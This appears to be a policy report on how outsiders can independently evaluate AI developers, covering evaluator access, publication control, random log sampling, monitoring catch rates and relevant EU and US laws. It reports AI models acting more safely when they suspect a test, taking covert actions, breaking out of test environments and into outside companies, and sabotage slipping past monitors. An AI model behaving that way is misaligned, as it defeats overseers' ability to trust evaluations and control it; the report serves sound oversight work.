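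AL3 access would give an outsider most of what it needs to measure task length, but would help much less with the other three metrics. The proposal covers four kinds of information (training data, deployment settings, the developer's own tests, and safeguards), none of which includes logs of how the company's staff use its agents. Those logs fall outside the proposal's scope, which is tests of dangerous abilities. Without them, an outsider could not count unauthorised actions in ordinary work, even if a law guaranteed AL3 access.

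### The case for white-box access

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its answers alone may mislead the tester. Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that evaluators should now assume this problem affects every black-box result.

Its most direct evidence comes from an experiment with OpenAI on an older model, o3, in which the researchers edited the model's chain of thought. When they removed passages where the model speculated about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, starting from a different baseline, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Ordinary outside testers could not have run this experiment, because they cannot edit a model's reasoning. In the first case, they would have reported only the 13.2 per cent rate, little more than half the rate measured after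 the passages were removed.

Reading a model's chain of thought may not be enough to tell whether it suspects a test. Anthropic searched the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview for signs of this suspicion. It found signs of unspoken suspicion in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model mentioned its suspicion in only 0.8 per cent. With a newer tool that describes internal states in words, Anthropic found signs of unspoken suspicion 16 per cent of the time.

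Apollo Research asks, at a minimum, for unedited chains of thought, the ability to train the model further, versions with fewer safeguards, and the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while it processes text). Anthropic has studied how a model behaves when the internal activity associated with suspecting a test is suppressed. Apollo Research wants outsiders to have the equivalent of any such tool a developer uses, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it.

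The case for giving outsiders the same access as developers is stronger than the evidence for any particular tool. Nobody can verify what a model believed, so a detector of unspoken suspicion has no reliable record to train on and may partly respond to the style of a test instead of the model's beliefs about it. The different tools also gave quite different rates. Suppressing the suspicion in Anthropic's models produced only some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo Research, which evaluates models as a business, has a professional interest in deeper access. But developers already use these methods in their own assessments, and an outsider without them would be checking the developer's figure with weaker tools.

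Logs of an agent's real work offer a partial alternative. What they record doesn't depend on whether the agent can recognise a test, although it may sometimes wrongly suspect that it is in one. Complete logs may therefore be more useful than white-box access for measuring the rate of unauthorised actions. They can't show what a model would do in a situation that has not yet arisen. For that, an evaluator still needs tests and a way to tell whether the model mistakes them for real work.

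### What Amodei and Altman promised

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, whom he saw as key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Reuters reports that he also said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

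The phrase is imprecise because employees of a large company do not all have the same access. Charnock and colleagues propose a better benchmark in their September paper. They want evaluators to have the same access as staff who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what people intend. Developers would also give evaluators anything else they asked for, unless they had a specific reason to refuse and explained it.

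According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic says embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's and will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. But when it named Accenture's Faculty as the first such evaluator, it had not yet worked out what evaluators could see or how they would report. Until it settles those details, its past conduct is better evidence of the access it will grant than its pledge is. It gave METR eleven weeks of data and interviews, withheld a few items, and redacted much of the resulting report.

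### OpenAI's programme of November 2026

OpenAI published its terms first, on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will assess OpenAI's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI said the organisations would have "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It added that the resources depend on what each evaluation needs.

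| Assessor | Subject | Access and main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months, with selected models, training records and flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records, all from that run |
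| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, mainly to inform OpenAI's own researchers |

(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score.)

METR's part comes closest to independent measurement. According to the OpenAI terms that thezvi quotes, METR will set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments within the chosen run. It could therefore estimate how often the model overstepped its limits during that run. The estimate might not apply to everyday use, because a model under pressure to score well in training may behave differently when staff give it ordinary work. METR had wanted a broad survey of misbehaviour, and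 argued in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring could detect the reasoning behind it. This approach follows its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which recommends building assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims. The method gives both sides a clear target, but it may leave a danger unexamined if no claim covers it.

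Sample size also matters for the claim about internal use, which one clear case of subversion would disprove but no sample can prove. If Apollo Research read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions and found no attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A company with a million sessions a month could therefore still have up to 300 attempts a month.

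The programme directly addresses only one of the four surrogates, the rate of unauthorised actions, and only in limited settings. A broader test of OpenAI's monitoring might produce a catch rate, but OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on its scope. None of the assessors will measure task length or the share of research that AI leads. Separately, thezvi objects that nobody in the programme will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the purpose Amodei had given for embedded evaluators.

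Transluce, one of the participants, has given the clearest assessment of whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more as it goes along, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. It also plans a more complete assessment with OpenAI in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

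OpenAI defends the programme as a beginning. The company told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Both points are fair. The November terms go well beyond an ordinary pre-release test, since they include training records and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they fall well short of what Altman promised two months earlier.

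### Talking to staff

Evaluators can learn from employees what to look for, which they rarely can from logs. OpenAI limits these conversations by allowing Apollo Research to talk freely only to staff the company has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to speak to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI responded that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

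Without access to Slack, one of these assessors could not repeat what Anthropic did with its own messages, even if OpenAI asked it to calculate how much of its research is led by AI. The assessor would also miss informal discussion of incidents that never reached an official file.

Apollo Research also cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the statement or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a reasonable purpose, because a junior employee may be wrong about how a system works. But it could also keep an accurate account of a problem unpublished if the only supporting evidence is in records that the evaluators cannot see.

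OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees has made such conversations more delicate. All three had been closely involved in the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, but he does not judge whether the dismissals were justified.

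The former employees focus on what happened to Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Mikita Balesni wrote that in his last week, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's promise, and said that nobody had a good answer. Korbak called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Both had just lost their jobs, but the terms that OpenAI and its assessors published support what they say about access.

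Their criticism does not show whether the dismissals were fair, because a company that restricts access too tightly can still have grounds to dismiss someone for a breach of confidence. Whether or not they were fair, an employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over information shared with outsiders will probably say less to the next evaluator. A written list of what staff may discuss, agreed before the assessment begins, would protect both employees and the company.

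### Who controls the published findings

Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October, weeks after making promises about publication, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One person said that by 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. While new firms learn how its models work, it reserves the right to comment on their reports and approve them. Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, will have less freedom to publish than METR if Anthropic counts it as a new firm. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators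 can disclose that it made major redactions.

Much then depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, a common kind of clause in the technology business. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 define confidential information broadly, including the outputs of unreleased models and any work that the assessor creates with them. If an outsider measured the task length of an unreleased model under these terms, the result would therefore be confidential, even if the outsider wrote the test and did the calculation itself. The excerpts also require OpenAI's written approval before publication and treat the contract's terms as confidential.

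The terms of November 2026 are better for the public in some respects. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the group's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce has editorial control over its report and will describe its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators.

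The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such models can include a company's most capable ones, and outsiders cannot test them without the company's permission. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a bad result would reach people with authority over the company. But outsiders would not know whether the committee had received a bad result or how it responded.

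Developers can also influence reports informally. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI. They said that OpenAI's redactions of non-public information were the only removals that mattered to their conclusions, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that some of their drafting and redaction decisions reflected a worry that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident.

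### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to restrict what evaluators see. An embedded evaluator may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project or notice how engineers solve a problem, and the developer cannot take that knowledge back. A small evaluator that works at several companies may unintentionally carry such knowledge between them. The token probabilities that make grey-box tests efficient can also reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Access also creates security risks. An attacker who broke into an evaluator's network could look for credentials that give access to a model, and details of how testers got around a safety filter would help others do the same.

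An evaluator's confidentiality rules are the first answer to concerns about leaks. METR has six levels of secrecy, with the strictest covering unreleased models. Staff refer to these models by codenames such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model is meant. Only the researchers testing a model can see its answers. New employees practise responding to awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

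These precautions are sensible, though the description of them is METR's own. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification. SOC 2 is a common security standard, but Type I covers only the design of an organisation's controls at one point in time, not how well they work over months. And if only a few researchers inside the evaluator can see the evidence, fewer colleagues can catch their mistakes.

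Developers can limit the risk of theft by having outsiders work in secure rooms. In European Central Bank inspections, the inspected bank provides a lockable office, and inspectors get read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, lawyers examine a rival's source code on secured computers. They cannot take copies away, and the code's owner logs every visit. Charnock and colleagues argue in their September paper that working on site can be safer than working remotely, because the developer does not have to provide sensitive access over the internet. A company can therefore cite security as a reason to embed evaluators as well as to exclude them.

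Evaluators who work in a locked room can still remember what they saw and take that knowledge to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join one, like the one-year restriction on some senior US bank examiners who want to work for a bank they supervised. They point out that a developer's own employees may be able to move directly to a rival. If so, six evaluators who have to wait a year add little to the risk the company already accepts from its staff.

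Some precautions against leaks would make the measurement less effective. Reuters describes a proposal to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams as they work. An observer could stop an evaluator from copying files, but could also see which problem the evaluator was investigating, and staff might speak less openly in front of a colleague. Physically separating evaluators from other projects reduces accidental leaks, but also makes evaluators less likely to discover a problem nobody told them to look for. Recording which files an evaluator opens, and checking those records only if a leak occurs, would do less harm.

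AI developers might also fear that a court will make them hand over an evaluator's notes. A US court once ordered Capital One, a bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a breach of its computer systems. The fear is plausible, since ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week as the November announcement, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear this legal risk, because an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would be of little use.

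The remaining reply is to let the developer redact secrets and require the evaluator to disclose that the developer did so. Readers then know that evidence is missing but can't judge it. If an evaluator writes that a company's monitoring is adequate and that the company redacted important evidence, readers still have to take the evaluator's word. A second outsider with permission to read the full version could check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, much as staff from engineering colleges repeated the pollution auditors' readings in Gujarat.

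Many risk metrics also reveal less than the evidence behind them. A developer can let an outsider report that its monitoring caught 77 per cent of planted sabotage while keeping the monitoring's design secret. If the figure would help an attacker, the evaluator could wait until the company had fixed the weakness, then publish the rates from before and after. The share of research led by AI is a harder case, because competitors could learn something about a company's speed from an accurate figure. But Anthropic has published its own version of this metric, so the company would find it hard to argue that an outsider's figure must stay secret.

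## Could an AI developer be measured without notice?

At present, evaluators are more likely than developers to get short notice. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, says that outsiders often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five working days for GPT-6 Astra but got four. The developer decides when such tests begin, so it can take as long as it wants to prepare.

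Outsiders could surprise a developer by arriving unannounced, choosing the model version or log period at random, keeping the content of their tests secret, or testing a public model anonymously. Each method detects different problems, and a developer could accept one and refuse the rest.

### Four kinds of surprise

An unannounced visit catches problems that staff could fix temporarily if they had a week's notice. An inspector might find that engineers had switched off a slow monitoring system to meet a deadline, that nobody had read the previous night's alarms, or that an experimental agent held passwords it did not need. None of METR's published assessments of unreleased models began with an unannounced visit.

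Much of the evidence at an AI company is stored in distant data centres, so an inspector may learn very little by walking into the office. Logging in to the company's systems without warning is the closest equivalent to entering a reactor's control room. Embedded evaluators may be able to do this, but staff who can see what an evaluator opens will soon know what the evaluator is investigating.

If an outsider picks model versions or log periods at random, the developer cannot select the evidence. Anthropic's figure for the share of its computing that went to safety covered a single week in July, and Meta tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4. Random selection by an outsider would have kept Anthropic from choosing the week and Meta from choosing the version. This works even if the developer knows the selection is coming, because it cannot improve what its agents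 have already done.

The company could still alter its records, but a cryptographic hash would expose the change. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. Each night the company would send the outsider the hash of that day's logs, which reveals nothing useful about their content. If the outsider later drew 14 March at random, it would calculate the hash of the file it received and compare it with the one sent that night. A match would show that the file had not changed since the company sent the hash, but not that the company had recorded everything in the first place. The outsider also needs a complete list of models and projects, because it cannot draw one that is not listed.

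Old logs can contain serious incidents that nobody noticed at the time. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) report that Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verifiers, so he has an interest in the conclusion he draws from this.

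Anthropic found the three break-ins through a targeted review, and a small random review could easily have missed them. If they had happened on different days in a 90-day period, a random sample of 12 days would have had a 35 per cent chance of including at least one. The closest anyone has come to outside sampling so far is METR's search of a single training run at OpenAI.

Keeping test content secret prevents a developer from training a model, or adjusting its monitoring, to pass a particular test. Outsiders already use this kind of surprise more than the others. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute write their own tests, and many benchmark makers hold some questions back. But a developer that runs the model on its own computers receives every question the evaluator sends, so the test may not stay secret after its first use. The evaluator then has to write new tests, run the model somewhere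 the developer cannot watch, or trust the developer not to look. Secrecy also does not stop the model from recognising that it is being tested.

Anonymous testing would catch a developer that gives evaluators a more cautious version than the one it sells, or that changes a model after the evaluation. Suppose a model refuses 490 of 500 dangerous requests in the official evaluation, but only 465 of 500 similar requests that the evaluator later sends through ordinary paid accounts. The drop from 98 to 93 per cent is nearly four times its standard error of 1.3 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

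Anyone with an account can try to test a developer's model without notice, and models that people can download are easier to test in private. Once METR had downloaded the DeepSeek and Qwen models, for example, it could have run them on its own computers without either developer seeing the questions. A developer that hosts its own model may notice a burst of dangerous requests and close the account. Anonymous testers also can't examine unreleased models or the company's internal monitoring, which matter most for loss of control.

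### What a random sample can show

Suppose that a developer's engineers switch off the monitoring of its AI agents on one day in ten, because the monitoring slows down urgent work. As with the polluting factory, an inspector who examines 12 randomly chosen days has a 72 per cent chance of including at least one day when the monitoring was switched off. Even 12 days of records are therefore a useful check, since one such day proves that the monitoring was not always on.

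The inspector needs far more evidence to show that almost nothing gets past the monitoring. Say the standard is that fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful actions escape. If the true escape rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the monitoring would catch all of n randomly drawn harmful actions with probability 0.999ⁿ. The inspector has to draw enough actions to bring this probability down to 5 per cent:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

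If the monitoring catches all of about 3,000 harmful actions, the inspector can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.1 per cent escape. If one action escapes, the inspector needs a sample of about 4,700 to support the same conclusion. Showing that fewer than 1 per cent escape takes only 299 actions, provided all of them are caught.

This test is hard to pass, even for a developer that meets the standard. If the monitoring misses only 1 in 2,000 harmful actions, it has a 22 per cent chance of catching 3,000 in a row, so the developer would fail nearly four times in five. If it misses 1 in 10,000, the developer would still fail about one time in four. A regulator that set this test would in effect require monitoring many times better than its announced standard.

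The 3,000 actions should also not all come from the same 12 days. Suppose the inspector takes 250 from each day, and the monitoring is off one day in ten but works perfectly the rest of the time. About 10 per cent of all harmful actions then escape, a hundred times the permitted rate, but there is a 28 per cent chance that the monitoring was on for all 12 days and the inspector sees a perfect record. Spreading the sample over a whole year avoids this and requires only about eight actions a day.

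### Knowing which actions were harmful

To draw harmful actions at random, the inspector needs a list of them. The developer's file of alarms can't serve as that list because it contains only actions that the monitoring caught. An inspector who drew 3,000 actions from it would report a perfect catch rate even if the monitoring had missed half of all harmful actions. The inspector therefore has to find out which actions were harmful without relying on the monitoring.

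Reading a random sample of everything a developer's AI agents did would in principle allow measurement without notice, but harmful actions are too rare for this to be practical. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitoring blocked about one decision in 47,000. If harmful actions were about that common, people would have to read about 141 million decisions to find 3,000 harmful ones.

A second AI system could read them instead, but it may miss the same kinds of action as the first. Suppose the monitoring catches 900 of 1,000 harmful actions, and the second system recognises those 900 but only 20 of the 100 that the monitoring missed. The inspector would then calculate a catch rate of 900/920, or 98 per cent, when the true rate is 90 per cent. A larger sample would not reveal the error, because the second system would keep missing the same kinds of action.

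Planting harmful actions is more practical, because the outsider designs each one and knows it is harmful. The outsider can use fake passwords and worthless copies of files, so nothing breaks if the monitoring fails. One or two people at the company have to know about the exercise, or staff might shut down a real project in response. The people who handle alarms should not know, since the outsider is also measuring their response.

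The result applies only to the kinds of sabotage that the outsider thought of, and an AI agent might use another. If the 3,000 planted actions are 100 minor variations on each of 30 ideas, and variations on the same idea succeed or fail together, the sample is only about as informative as 30 independent draws. Catching all 3,000 would then show only that fewer than about 10 per cent of such ideas escape detection.

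### Standing access as an alternative

An outside evaluator could not plant eight actions a day for a year if it had to arrange each one separately. It needs standing access, which is permission that stays in force between tests. With that access, it does not have to ask the developer before each measurement, so the developer gets no warning.

One suggestion is that once ten people at the company can use a model, at least one outside evaluator must be able to use it too. The evaluator could be METR under a voluntary agreement, or a government-approved auditor if the rule became law. A small program could show the evaluator every change in who has permission to use which model, with code names to protect secrets.

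Under this rule, the developer could not wait until two weeks before release to give the evaluator access if its own engineers had been using the model for months. The evaluator could also test models that the developer never intends to release. If SecureBio had received access to Astra when OpenAI's tenth employee did, the length of the official testing period would have mattered much less.

The threshold leaves loopholes. A company could restrict a sensitive model to nine people, or let thousands of AI agents use it while few people do. The rule would have to count automated use too, because a model that mainly serves other AI systems may be the most important one to test for loss of control. The evaluator would also need a way to check that the list of permissions was complete.

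Permission to use a model also doesn't cover the company's logs or live monitoring, so an outsider who wanted to measure the catch rate would need a second rule granting access to those. Both rules would take work to maintain, because engineers would have to keep unreleased models available to outsiders while rebuilding the systems that run those models.

For an AI developer, giving an outsider standing access and having them examine logs from randomly chosen periods is probably more valuable than unannounced visits. Agents' actions leave records that the outsider can examine later, and a company that doesn't know which period the outsider will choose has to behave well in all of them. Unannounced visits would still help with things that leave poor records, such as how seriously staff take an alarm or whether they know the rules they are meant to follow.

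### Who may measure under existing laws and proposals

| Law or agreement | Who measures | Can the developer refuse? | Does the developer get notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | Not without risking a fine | Yes, with reasons and a deadline |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | A private auditor that the developer hires | It must have an audit but chooses the auditor | Yes in practice, because it arranges the audit |
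| California SB 813 | Private verifiers that the state designates | Yes | Left to the developer and verifier |
| California AB 1405, from 2029 | Private auditors on a state register | The law regulates auditors and does not order audits | Left to the developer and auditor |
| FRONTIER Act, a federal bill | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Not if the bill becomes law | Regulations would set the minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments |
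| White House accord | An outside auditor or evaluator | Yes, because the accord is voluntary | No reported pledge to accept surprise |

### What the EU can demand

The EU has the strongest powers over the models themselves. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the AI Act, or to investigate systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that developers must grant access or face fines. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

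*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets the European Commission demand source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), access to the computers that run the model, and "all levels of access granted to employees" of the company. These demands carry the threat of a fine, which Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access does not.

The developer still gets notice. The AI Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. The formal request must then state the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons and a deadline, which the Commission may extend if the developer gives good grounds. The developer may also object to an appointed expert it considers unqualified or not independent enough.

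These rules still allow the other kinds of surprise. The request must state its purpose but need not list the tests. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This would let evaluators keep a test secret after using it, even when the model runs on the developer's computers. A request might also cover several versions of a model and let the Commission choose among them after the deadline, although the regulation does not mention random selection.

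Switching off logs is itself risky. AI agents have broken out of test environments, and Anthropic discovered what its models had done only because it had kept records. Evaluators who ask a developer to stop logging should therefore keep complete logs themselves. Both texts also deal only with access to a model, and do not clearly entitle the Commission to plant sabotage among the developer's own working agents, which it would have to do to measure the catch rate.

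The AI Act provides for unannounced inspections, but mainly of things other than developers' risk metrics. Article 60 requires member states to let their market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that check products) make unannounced inspections, on site or remotely, when companies test high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions. Software that screens job applicants is one example of a high-risk system. A 2019 regulation lets the same authorities inspect sites unannounced and obtain samples of products "under a cover identity", and Article 74 adds that they may do both remotely where appropriate.

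Article 75 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. In principle, EU officials could therefore test a public chatbot under a false name. Article 92 contains no equivalent power over the underlying model, or over a model that the company uses only internally. That omission was a choice, since EU law already lets the Commission's competition officials make surprise inspections of companies they suspect of running a cartel.

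### State laws in Illinois and California

In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described Illinois's new law as the only AI law in the United States that requires an outside audit. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, they must hire an auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act's safety requirements, which include following their own published safety framework.

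An audit under the Act checks whether a company followed its own framework and does not measure risk independently. If a company commits in its framework to testing its monitoring every three months, the auditor can check that the tests took place and that the company acted on the results, but the Act does not require the auditor to plant any sabotage or calculate a catch rate. A vague framework would also give the auditor little to check.

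Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor. The company must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not provide for surprise visits, which would be impractical if the auditor had to arrange access to a reading room.

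A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and a much smaller share for the largest. A developer must publish the audit report, with any redactions it can justify, and keep an unredacted copy. But DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see that copy, so officials may struggle to tell whether the redactions hide an important finding.

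Illinois officials can also get information without the company knowing in advance. The Act protects employees who handle the risk of safety incidents if they report to the state a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the Act. An employee could reveal that the company had switched off its monitoring, which an auditor might never see on an announced visit. But the state would depend on somebody being willing to take the personal risk of reporting it.

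California approved two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to use one. SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These verifiers may charge the companies they assess, but their payment may not depend on the result. The law expressly says that no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. An audit may still be useful to a developer, because a court can consider it as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, in a lawsuit over harm from the developer's AI system.

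CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the second law, which creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors can offer or carry out the audits it covers. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the state. These rules may make audits more trustworthy, but they do not give auditors access to a company that refuses them.

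State oversight of verifiers could make it harder to keep tests secret. Applicants under SB 813 must tell the state which benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and designated verifiers must file an annual summary of their methods. A verifier can describe a method without disclosing the individual tests, and the law allows redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The state would still need to keep the applications confidential, because a developer that obtained the tests could train its models to pass them.

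### Federal proposals and the White House accord

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a national system of licensed verifiers. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Large developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with their own frameworks. According to BillTrack50, licensed verifiers would also assess "very large" developers on an ongoing basis. This group would include developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years.

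Besides checking compliance, the verifiers would assess whether a developer's framework is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk if followed properly, according to King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods when it applied for a licence. Depending on the plan the Commerce Department approved, it could take independent measurements or just read the developer's documents.

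The bill also gives verifiers a strong reason to find problems. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, unless the verifier had reported the failure and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer did not carry out. A lenient verifier would risk its whole business, not just one client. The rule might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by reporting every minor doubt, which would make serious warnings harder to spot.

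The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the verifiers' assessments, and these could include random sampling or unannounced tests. Cybersecurity Dive quotes a summary of what appears to be an earlier draft, under which verifiers would get "sufficient access to company materials". The quoted phrase doesn't specify when they would get it. The bill would also override state laws that impose new audit duties on AI developers. This would probably eliminate the Illinois audit requirement and make the federal rules more important.

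The White House accord of September 2026 has no legal force. According to NPR, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values. They also pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. A company that turned away an unannounced evaluator would not be breaking the law, and it could choose an evaluator that always gave advance notice.

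### When a US inspector needs a warrant

If Congress or a state created public AI inspectors, their power to enter without notice would be subject to the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho refused to let a workplace-safety inspector into the part of his premises closed to the public. The Supreme Court ruled that the inspector needed a warrant, even though an Act of Congress had authorised inspections without one.

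An inspection that requires a warrant can still be unannounced. The Court said that an agency can obtain a warrant without evidence that the company has broken a rule, as long as it selected the company under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company. An AI inspectorate could therefore choose a company by lottery, get a warrant to inspect it and arrive without notice.

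The Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries. By 2015 it had recognised four: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running car scrapyards. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it set three conditions for such inspections:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work.
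- The law must tell owners what inspections to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court refused to add hotels to the list, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Congress could argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk, but a court might well decide that AI companies do not belong on the list, because the four recognised industries were extensively regulated and the United States has few rules specific to AI development. A lottery would help meet the third condition in *Burger*, because it would limit an inspector's freedom to single out a company or visit it repeatedly.

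*Patel* may be especially relevant to activity logs. The police had demanded hotels' guest records on the spot, and the Court held that a hotel must first be able to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. An AI company that received a demand for its logs might have the same right, which would give it notice and time to tamper with them. If the company had already sent an outsider a hash of each day's logs, the inspector could later detect any change it made to them during the review.

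These limits do not apply when the company consents. US nuclear operators, for example, must permit inspections as a condition of their licences. The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government and those who act for it, so it does not normally apply to a private evaluator working under a contract. A court might apply it to a private auditor whom the law forced a company to admit. But an AI developer could agree to random log checks and unannounced visits by an evaluator such as METR without any new law.

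## What would it cost, and who could do the work?

Even if an AI developer agreed to random log checks and unannounced visits, someone would have to write the tests, read the logs and pay for the computing. In 2026, the best-known evaluators raised money faster than they hired people.

### The size of the field

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions METR received in all of 2024. The comparison is rough because donors may spread a commitment over several years, but METR clearly has much more to spend than before. Its staff has grown more slowly. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* counted 20 employees in 2024, and METR had fewer than 50 full-time employees by October 2026.

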